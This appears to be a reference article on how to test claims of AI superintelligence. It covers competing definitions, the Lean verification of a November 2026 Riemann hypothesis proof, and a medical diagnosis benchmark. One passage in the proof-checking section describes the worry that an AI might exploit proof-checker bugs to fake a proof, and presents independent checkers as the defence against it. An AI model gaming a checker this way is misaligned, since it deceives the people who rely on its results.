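# How to Test a Claim That an Algorithm Is Superintelligent

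## What a claim of superintelligence says, and what a test of it must do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the word its usual definition, an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The definition can apply to more than machines, but people now use the word almost only for artificial intelligence (AI). For decades it described something nobody had built. The claim that superintelligence had arrived was made in November 2026, after an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anyone who wants to check such a claim first has to find out what it asserts, because the word alone leaves most of that unclear.

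### Superintelligence, AGI and narrow superhuman performance

People often confuse superintelligence with narrow superhuman performance and with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow superhuman performance means doing better than any person at one task or in one field. AGI means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though its exact definition is in dispute. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) defines it as an AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can. Lecturers at the University of Notre Dame require only that it can do all or almost all of what an ordinary adult can. The first definition is much more demanding, since some humans can do research mathematics and the ordinary adult cannot. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane complain that writers often use "AGI" and "superintelligence"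 interchangeably.

A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive, but nobody thinks it is superintelligent. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) says Bostrom's definition has to mention many domains because machines have long outdone people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. In *Science in the Age of Algorithmic Chrysopoeia?*, a 2024 commentary on how to evaluate claims of superintelligence, Aliman and Kester object to weakening "superintelligent" to "superintelligent at this task". They argue that the weaker claim would also apply to the calculator, which would make the word meaningless.

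Chess programs are more impressive than calculators but belong in the same class. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, developed styles of play unlike any that humans had used. The University of Notre Dame lecturers point out that it still cannot order food in a restaurant or pass a college philosophy course.

A system that outdid every living expert in one science, such as chemistry, would be harder to classify. Chemistry research also draws on other skills, including statistics, planning and responding to referees, so the system would be much broader than a chess program and would probably be good at other things too. By Bostrom's definition, it would still be superhuman in only one domain. "Narrow superhuman performance" is the right term for it, though slightly strained, and nobody has set the number of fields at which performance stops being narrow.

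A stricter standard requires the system to outdo all of humanity working together. Thousands of chemists who share instruments and catch one another's mistakes over decades get results that no single chemist could, so a system might outperform every individual chemist and still fall short of the profession. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, he uses this standard for cognitive "superpowers," which an AI has only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization.

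The breadth of a system's abilities and the strength of the opposition it can beat vary independently. A good chess engine would very probably beat all of humanity playing as one team, but it can only play chess. An AGI that matched an ordinary adult could do nearly every kind of task, yet might never beat a specialist at any of them.

### One word, many definitions

Bostrom's definition is one of several in use. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, from the late 1990s, makes the comparison with the best human brains, where the book's wording is "humans". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines the term for readers concerned with national security. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition and has more than 71,000 signatures, has published two definitions.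 The second is in its press release for the campaign, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in the US Congress that uses another definition, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Margin |
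|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1990s paper | practically every field | the best human brains | "much smarter" |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | virtually all domains of interest | humans | "greatly" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | nearly all cognitive tasks | humans | "vastly" |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement | essentially all cognitive tasks | all humans | "significantly" |
| Hardin, press release | most cognitive tasks | all humans | any |
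| Sanders and Casar, in Roll Call | "across domains" | human cognition | any |
| US executive order, September 2026 | any prediction, recommendation or decision | nobody | none |

A system that was superhuman at three-fifths of cognitive tasks and useless at the rest would meet the definition in the press release but not the one in the Statement. Both definitions are hard to apply because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks. "All humans" can mean each human individually or all humans together, so it is unclear whether a system must outperform the best chemist or the whole profession. Sanders and Casar's definition also covers any system capable of destroying humanity, so a program that was good only at designing pathogens might qualify.

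The last row of the table comes from a change of vocabulary. In September 2026, President Donald Trump complained that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported. On September 29 he issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI in their letters, websites and reports. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition. SI covers whatever an existing statute calls artificial intelligence, namely a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and phone route planners both meet this definition.

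According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order leaves the reach of existing law unchanged but instructs the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition of SI. Usage is inconsistent in the meantime. Giella found both terms on a single State Department page, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for frontier models that are near or past "the high bar of super intelligence". For now, a federal agency can accurately call a mail-sorting system "Super Intelligence", so the label doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

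### The parts of a claim

To be testable, a claim of superintelligence must specify the system, the tasks, the baseline, the conditions, the evidence and who judges. The baseline is the person, group or civilization that the system is compared with, together with the time, tools and money each side gets. Most of the definitions in the table address only the tasks and, loosely, who the system is compared with.

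The conditions of a test, such as its time limit, can change who wins. *Superintelligence 5*, another set of reading-group notes, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes. A speed superintelligence thinks as a human does but much faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. A one-hour contest favours a speed superintelligence. Given a year, the humans may catch up, and if they don't, the case for a difference in quality is stronger. A company that sets ten thousand copies of a model against one professor is testing the copies as a collective.

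Nobody could test an announcement that said only, "Our AI is now a better chemist than any human." If the company updated its model every week, and its staff chose the questions and threw away the poor answers, the announcement would credit the model with work that the staff did. The claim therefore has to specify one version, frozen on a given date, with a list of its tools and no human help once a question has been entered. It also has to specify a task, because "chemist" covers dozens of activities, most of them hard to score. Planning how to make a molecule that nobody has made before is central to the job and checkable, so outsiders should draw 100 such molecules after the freeze, by a rule they have published beforehand.

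"Any human" is out of reach too, since nobody can line up every chemist alive. The nearest substitute is an open contest, in which any team may enter and the system has to beat the best of them. Both sides get two weeks, the same databases and the same budget. Two laboratories with no stake in the result then follow the routes at the bench without knowing whose they are, and a route succeeds if both laboratories end up with the right molecule at an agreed purity. The announcement has become something like this:

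> Version X, frozen on 1 March and running without human help, will find working routes to at least 20 more of 100 new molecules than the best human team that enters. Each side will have two weeks and the same budget, and two independent laboratories will count the results.

If the two sides were equally good, one of them would gain a lead that large by chance less than once in a hundred contests, so either a win or a loss on those terms would be informative.

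It would mean less than the original announcement, though, because route planning is only one part of chemistry, and a program might excel at it by methods that don't help with the rest. This is a problem of what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability its users think it measures. Testing for superintelligence would also require repeating the exercise in virtually every field. Nobody can run every contest, but a string of wins in fields picked at random would support the general claim. How much a loss counts against the claim depends on its wording. Aliman and Kester hold that it is irrational to call an algorithm absolutely superintelligent as long as humanity does even one task of interest more reliably. Bostrom's "virtually all" would allow a few such failures, but it is unclear how many.

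### Evidence in the deepfake era

Aliman, of Utrecht University, and Kester, of the Dutch research organization TNO, asked how to evaluate these claims "in the deepfake era", when anyone can cheaply generate convincing video, text, data and research papers. They worry about scientists who raise or lower their confidence with each new piece of evidence, which may be forged. They write that such scientists offer an "attack surface" to malicious people, for instance those who know the psychology of stage magic.

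How far a demonstration should move an observer depends on the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a real superintelligence would produce a certain impressive video 90% of the time. If the video would appear only 1% of the time without a superintelligence, the ratio is 90, and an observer who had put the odds of the claim at 1 to 100 should now think them nearly even. If faking becomes easy and that 1% rises to 45%, the ratio falls to 2, and the odds improve only to 1 to 50.

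Aliman and Kester conclude that forgeable evidence is not enough, and they also want a transparent explanation of how the system works. That may be more than the problem requires. An observer who honestly accounts for forgery in the second probability makes no mistake, but learns less from each video. But a test meant to convince people needs evidence that remains hard to forge.

### Five requirements

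A framework here means a definition of the ability being tested and a procedure for deciding whether a system has it. The five requirements below are this reference's own working criteria for judging frameworks, and no standards body has issued them. Aliman and Kester have three stricter criteria.

1. The tasks and the baseline are explicit. Otherwise two people can look at the same result and both declare themselves right, and nobody can even raise the question of construct validity.
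2. The scale continues above the best humans. If a gifted person can reach the top mark, a system slightly better than that person and one vastly better will get the same score.
3. The evidence is hard to fake. A compound in a stranger's flask meets this requirement far better than a screen recording does.
4. Outsiders can repeat the test. The companies that make these claims stand to profit from them, and a single demonstration on a company's own premises may be the best of many attempts.
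5. The result can come out either way. Under the executive order's definition every spam filter passes, while a definition that rules out machines in advance would fail all of them. In both cases the verdict is known before anyone has looked at the system.

These requirements sometimes conflict. Keeping the questions secret makes a high score harder to fake, because a developer can't train a model on the answers, but it also keeps outsiders from rerunning the test. The further a scale extends above the best humans, the fewer people can mark the answers.

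## The claim of November 2026: superintelligence after the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people announce such proofs every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but published no paper. The next day the Lean community declared the proof correct, and the day after that Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived.

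The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the simplest version. Suppose each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, independently of all the others, where ln is the natural logarithm. According to the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to n never differs from this model's prediction by much more than √n. Up to a trillion, for example, the model predicts about 37,607,950,000 primes. The actual count is about 38,000 lower, a difference well below the square root of a trillion, which is a million. Checking cases can never rule out a larger n that breaks the rule, and for 167 years nobody found a proof that no such n exists.

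### What Musk and Wang claimed

Many news reports paraphrased Musk, but *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026), an item on the Dutch weblog GeenStijl, reproduces his post of 22 November: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." Musk does not name a system, tasks or a baseline in the post.

Musk's other posts make his meaning less clear. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that he called the proof "another" stunning achievement of superintelligence the same day, so he may have thought that superintelligence existed before Alpöge's announcement. Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026) reports that he also wrote that a SpaceX landing had not used AI, "but we will be using a lot of SI in the future". Here "SI" sounds like the White House's new name for all AI, though the word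 "unequivocal" in his first post suggests he meant more there. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test*, he said that a proof would go beyond current human ability and so meet his definition of superintelligence. The article is a weak source, since it calls the hypothesis unresolved more than two weeks after the proof came out. If it reports him correctly, Musk counts a single superhuman result as superintelligence, while most people would call it narrow superhuman performance.

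Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Wang expects models to become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and wrote that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence. He also called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. Wang's post is a forecast, because know-how is part of cognitive performance by Bostrom's definition, and a system that lacks it in most fields is not yet superintelligent.

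Both posts conflate three claims: that the theorem is proved, that an AI did the decisive work, and that this AI is superintelligent. A reader could accept the proof but doubt how much Claude contributed, or give Claude nearly all the credit and still deny that it is superintelligent.

### Checking 17 million lines

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are far too many steps to check by hand, so in Lean a small component called the kernel tests each one against a fixed set of rules. The kernel applies the same test whether a professor, a student or a machine wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author.

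Users do have to trust a few other things. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. The post sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by an AI.

He first asks whether the statement in the code matches the statement in the announcement. His example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. In Lean this is false, because the natural numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. That version can't be proved, but a mistake that weakens the statement can turn a famous conjecture into something easy to prove. Sometimes the code isn't meant to match. In October 2026 OpenAI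 released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, and Buzzard found that in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to check, because Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, already contained a definition that experts had vetted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) prints it. It says that if the zeta function, which encodes the primes, is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. This is Riemann's own version, and it is equivalent to the one about counting primes. A mathematician can read the definition in a minute. Other famous problems are much harder to state in Lean. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture,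 a problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of new code. A reader would have to check all of them to know what a proof had proved.

Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Checking this can be difficult for a long proof. When Anthropic sent him 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Alpöge's archive is larger, but Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that all 175,187 of its modules, or files of code, compiled without errors. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic, the company whose result he was checking. That would be a weakness if nobody else had checked, but the Lean and Mathlib communities'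 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the archive and got the same proof file.

Then somebody has to check that the code proves the right statement. A human or AI author could redefine a term somewhere in the 17 million lines so that "Riemann hypothesis" meant something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that this statement was identical to the theorem at the end of Alpöge's archive.

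The last question is whether the proof is valid. Someone could fake a proof by assuming the hypothesis as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, and deriving it in one line. Sutherland found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which most Lean proofs use. One lets a proof treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, another allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and the third concerns grouping equivalent objects. Lean's kernel then replayed all 175,187 modules and rejected none.

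### Why one checker was not enough

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, from which anything can be derived, including the Riemann hypothesis. For years people found very few such bugs, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and there was a short spike of discoveries in the Lean kernel and other checkers (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Some people began to worry that an AI told to prove a hard theorem might look for a bug instead. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, says he has not seen an AI try this unless somebody asked it to. But the Riemann hypothesis has resisted proof since 1859, so an AI told to prove it would have a reason to look for a bug.

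The usual defence is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, because a false step that one accepts due to a bug will probably fail in the others. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted Alpöge's complete proof after about 28 minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, passed every module, though five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. Two older checkers could not check the proof because they did not support one of its constructions, so they neither accepted nor rejected it.

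Independent programs cannot catch a flaw in the logic that they all implement. Breitner had recently built a checker, con-leche, to address this problem. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the file in just over three minutes. The volunteers ran these checks on an exported copy of the proof, which contains only data, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

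The theorem is proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced "full confidence" in the result on 21 November, and Maier reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of anything being "fishy" was "approximately zero". Outsiders can repeat much of the checking, since Sutherland has published the files and commands, and con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

Nobody can yet explain the proof from beginning to end, including Alpöge, who says he has not mastered large parts of it. The ordinary-prose version he drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede deny that something nobody understands is a proof in the full sense. That dispute is about what mathematics is for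 and does not change the fact that the hypothesis is true.

A proof checker's results also don't show who found the proof. They would have been the same if Alpöge had written every line himself.

### Who did the work

The main evidence about Claude's share of the work is Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge describes a division of labour that changed as the work went on. He was trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem, and he then steered the work to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe", and near the end it "far outpaced" him.

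He gives one example in detail. The proof descends from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on the related problem of counting an equation's solutions. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeated roots each time they occur. So if one can build such a polynomial with every solution of the equation as a tenfold root, there are at most 100 solutions. The method depends on repeated roots, which have no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. According to Alpöge, Claude's idea was to imitate the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function into another one with a different group of symmetries. For primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, or a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this line of the note to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

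If the account is right, Claude supplied at least one of the central ideas. But Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and he published the note one day after the company's stock-market debut. He addressed the timing himself and called the cynical explanation false. His admission that he doesn't understand much of the proof makes the account more believable, since he could hardly have contributed parts he doesn't yet understand. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, so an archive of 17 million lines would mean about 400,000 a day, which no person could write. The archive's size is therefore evidence of who did the writing, but the dispute is mostly about who had the ideas.

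The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus believes that current AI could not have solved the Riemann hypothesis by itself. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he objects to the widespread impression that it did. He writes that Alpöge is an exceptionally talented mathematician who guided the work for months and did not just type in "Solve Riemann".

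Nobody has published the experiment that would settle this, though two earlier episodes come close. Anthropic reported that its staff had previously asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude failed but found a related result. This seems to support Marcus, but a lot had changed by November. Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI announcing a result connected with Stepanov's method. OpenAI's October papers also included a weaker version of the hypothesis, which confined the zeros of the zeta function to a band around the line where Riemann expected them. So Claude may have succeeded the second time because it had Alpöge's help, because the model was better, or because other people's AI systems had already made some progress toward a proof.

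The other episode is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that overwhelmed Buzzard's computer. Claude worked on it largely alone for eleven days, and people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic. That is close to typing in "Solve Fermat". But Claude's job was to put into Lean a proof that mathematicians had known since the 1990s. The episode therefore shows that Claude could carry out an enormous mathematical project largely on its own when a proof was already known. It is unclear whether Claude could have worked out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge.

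"Decisive" may also be the wrong word to argue about. If neither of them would have succeeded alone in those six weeks, both contributions were decisive, and asking for percentages makes little sense. The evidence does support the weaker claim that Claude contributed original ideas good enough to have made a human mathematician famous. Marcus wrote that he had not heard of any new techniques in the proof, which is hard to reconcile with what Alpöge says about the theta lifts.

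### From a proof to superintelligence

If Claude deserves nearly all the credit, the case for superintelligence starts from an unusually strong human baseline. On this one task, Claude and Alpöge succeeded where generations of the best mathematicians had failed. Mowshowitz writes that one of those mathematicians, Alessandro Maria Masullo, may have been getting closer with a different approach, but that his 940-page manuscript is, by his own account, far from ready.

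People had also named the task in advance. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls Sutherland saying in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". This matters because an AI that solves an obscure problem may have tried a thousand others first, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was already famous before the claim.

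Forecasters were badly wrong about the timing. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for when the hypothesis would be resolved was 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. One commentator concluded that the problem must have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, agreed but replied that finding radically better AI algorithms might then be "easier than expected" too. Both could be right. The surprise shows that forecasters misjudged the problem, the machines, or both, but it doesn't measure how broad the machine's abilities are.

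Marcus's real disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is about breadth. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should extend to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this includes improving AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but the same production line might get there soon. Like Wang, Yudkowsky is making a prediction. If the comparison holds, superintelligence had not arrived in November, but people should still be alarmed.

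Marcus agrees that testing made the difference but draws the opposite conclusion. Mathematics has Lean, which can check a proof mechanically, and Mathlib, which hundreds of people, possibly more, spent years building. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like them. He compares the proof to IBM's computer Deep Blue beating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess. The comparison is weaker than it looks because engineers built Deep Blue to play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for programming and office work.

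The argument about testing is better. "Anything you can definitely test" includes things that take minutes to test and things that take a decade. Con-leche can check the whole Riemann proof in minutes, so an AI working in Lean can make a mistake, find out and try again thousands of times a day. A drug trial takes years and tests one drug. If Yudkowsky's methods depend on quick answers, they should do much more for programming than for medicine. AI research is somewhere in between, since a small experiment may take an hour and training a large model takes months. People can find out how far the methods extend by trying them, but not from the proof alone.

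The two possibilities that matter most here are that the system is superhuman at nearly everything, or that it is superhuman at mathematics and mediocre at everything else. Either kind of system might well have proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof barely raises the odds of the first relative to the second. It is, however, strong evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what people have already written.

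Useful evidence would come from tasks that a system good only at mathematics would fail. Marcus quotes a complaint that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Both tasks would be reasonable first tests. Outsiders could also take the version of Claude that Alpöge used and enter it in contests like the chemistry one described earlier, but in many fields, including some where answers can't be checked quickly. In medicine, it might have to predict, before the trials begin, which of 200 drugs will work. The organizers would have to publish the failures as well as the successes, since the successes alone would look much the same for a broad system and a narrow one.

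The tests would also have to separate Claude's contribution from that of its helpers. Outsiders could give one set of unsolved problems to Claude alone and a comparable set to Claude working with an expert of Alpöge's standing. If the pair did no better than Claude alone, Marcus's objection would be much weaker. If the pair did much better, the expert would be supplying something Claude lacked even in mathematics, and it would be hard to maintain that Claude greatly exceeded human performance in virtually all other fields.

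## Why "human-level" is a weak yardstick

The dispute over Claude's proof is largely about how Claude compares with people. A machine that matches people is usually called "human-level", and many people treat that level as the last stage before superintelligence. Aliman and Kester write that the term is "not a useful scientific expression". Their reason concerns how a civilization could recognize an equal, but the term also has simpler problems. A medical study from the month before the Riemann proof illustrates most of them.

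On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a paper in *Science* about MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients in simulated cases. Microsoft AI titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians who could use textbooks and online references found it in 36%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) calls the system "more than twice as accurate as general physicians" on such cases.

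*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) explains how the test works and reports results for an earlier version of the system. Each of the 304 cases starts with two or three sentences, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and trouble breathing. The doctor or the AI then asks questions and orders tests. A second AI model, which has the full case file, gives them only the findings they request. A third model then compares their diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

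### Which humans, and at which tasks

The 36% is an average for generalists. In the 2025 version of the study, 21 generalists without reference works averaged 20%, and the best of them reached 41%. A system that scored 30% would have been better than the average doctor and worse than the best one. Adults with no medical training would probably score close to zero, so almost any system would be at human level compared with them. The medical profession as a whole scored 100%, in a sense, because doctors worked out the diagnoses in the answer key, though they had the real patient in front of them and often much more time. A score of 83% is therefore far above human level or somewhat below it, depending on which humans it is compared with.

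In *Acentric Intelligence*, Aliman objects to dividing people into skilled and unskilled groups and wants the baseline to be all of human civilization, the largest group of people. That removes the ambiguity about which people to compare against, but no individual human would then be at human level.

The word "level" is also misleading because it suggests that a system's abilities rise together, and often they don't. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardized cases. All of the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain what is known so far. A hospital therefore could not infer one skill from the other in these models, as one would expect it could with a doctor.

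Averaging the scores makes this worse. Suppose a system scores twice as high as people on half of a set of tasks and zero on the rest. Its average equals the human average, but it doesn't perform like a human on any of the tasks. Performance can also be uneven within a single task. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a version of the chess computer Deep Blue that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur, and asks whether it would be good at chess. Chess ratings work for people partly because very few people play this unevenly.

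### Time, tools and attempts

Microsoft's result depended heavily on which tools the physicians could use. Without textbooks and online references, they correctly diagnosed 22% of the complex cases, and the system was nearly four times as accurate. When they had the references, it was 2.3 times as accurate. Neither figure is the true measure of the system's advantage, and a doctor in a clinic can also telephone a colleague.

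Time may have mattered as well. The doctors in the 2025 study had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case, though the journal had chosen the cases for being difficult and instructive. Nobody knows how the same doctors would have done with a day per case. The researchers also barred them from using search engines because the answers are online.

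Money mattered less. The doctors ordered tests that would have cost an average of $2,963 per case, while the most accurate version of MAI-DxO spent $7,184 and got 85.5% right. But a cheaper version spent about $2,400 and still got 80% right, so the doctors would have scored lower even with equal budgets.

The number of attempts is easier to overlook. The $7,184 version ran several simulated panels of doctors on each case and had a further panel choose the best diagnosis. Extra attempts help more when someone can recognize the good one. A system that solves a problem on one try in ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent tries. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can pick out the proof that works, so users can fairly say the system solves the problem 88% of the time when given 20 tries. Medicine often has no such checker, so a patient isn't much better off with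 20 diagnoses than with one.

### Exams written for people

Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well on humans. The dog would score zero because it can't read, even though dogs clearly have some intelligence. Psychologists would say the test lacks external validity, meaning that conclusions that hold for the people it was developed on don't carry over to other subjects.

With AI, the error is usually to overestimate the system. An examiner assumes that a medical student who answers 200 questions correctly could also answer thousands of others, because hardly anyone could pass by memorizing the right 200. A language model might have read all 200 in training. To test for this, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases until they had finished designing the system. Most of those cases came out after the models' training data ended. The system did about as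 well on them as on the older ones, so memorization probably doesn't explain its score.

A test can also be valid for machines but a poor guide to the work. The press release for another study of AI and doctors' reasoning, published in *Science*, said that the AI had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called this too optimistic in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The model had given second opinions about what might be wrong with the patients, but had not made decisions in real time or managed anyone's care, which is most of what emergency doctors do.

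### Distance above the mark

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to exceed human performance "greatly", so a tester has to measure how far the system exceeds it. Many tests can't measure a large gap because people already score close to the maximum. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, a study of emergency department cases, expert physicians made the right diagnosis 92% of the time. One ChatGPT model scored 97% and two others scored 99%. No system could have beaten the physicians by more than eight percentage points. The scores also don't show which of the two models at 99% is better, or whether either could handle much harder cases.

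Burden proposes measuring what a system can do instead of the share of questions it gets right. For a maze-solving system, the tester would report the largest maze the system can reliably solve. That figure doesn't change when someone adds easy mazes to the test, and it has no upper limit. The method is hard to apply to most intellectual work, which has no equivalent of a maze's size.

Microsoft's complex cases are better in this respect, since there is a lot of room between the generalists' 36% and 100%. But because the human score is low, a system that got 40% of the cases right would beat the generalists and still be wrong about most of the patients.

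### The same 83% against other opponents

Nori and colleagues ask whether to compare such systems with individual physicians or with hospital teams. The question is fair because the 2025 version of MAI-DxO was built like a team. One language model played five doctors in turn. The first kept a ranked list of likely diseases, the second chose tests, the third argued against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objected to expensive tests, and the fifth checked the others' work. The October 2026 study still used individual physicians for comparison.

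Suppose that four generalists, each right 36% of the time, work on every case, that their errors are independent, and that the group always recognizes the right answer when one member suggests it. The chance that all four miss is 0.64⁴, or about 17%, so the team finds the diagnosis in 83% of cases and ties with the algorithm. Real teams would do worse, because generalists tend to miss the same cases and groups sometimes talk themselves out of the right answer. If all four always failed on the same cases, the team would score only 36%. The real figure is probably between 36% and 83%, and an experiment could measure it fairly cheaply.

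Specialists could change the result too. If a generalist sends 80% of patients to the right specialist, who then makes the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, together they get 72% right and do worse than MAI-DxO. If both figures were 95%, the pair would get 90% right and do better. These percentages are invented, since the study didn't include specialist teams, but they are plausible, and small changes in them reverse the result.

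Some real patients are healthy, but everyone in the 304 cases had something that needed a diagnosis, so the researchers could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease in a healthy person. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients with some complaint have a rare disease. At the rates in the study, the system would catch about eight of them and a generalist about four. If the system also wrongly diagnosed the disease in 5% of the other 990 patients, and the generalist in 1%, the system would raise about 50 false alarms and the generalist about 10. Whether four more correct diagnoses are worth 40 more false alarms depends on the disease and on how dangerous the treatment is.

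The simulated patients were also unusually helpful. They answered in clinical language, and when someone ordered a test the original doctors hadn't done, the model with the case file made up a plausible result. On more typical emergency cases, also simulated, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, which reduced the system's lead from 47 percentage points to 33. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, EconoTimes reports, but has given no start date.

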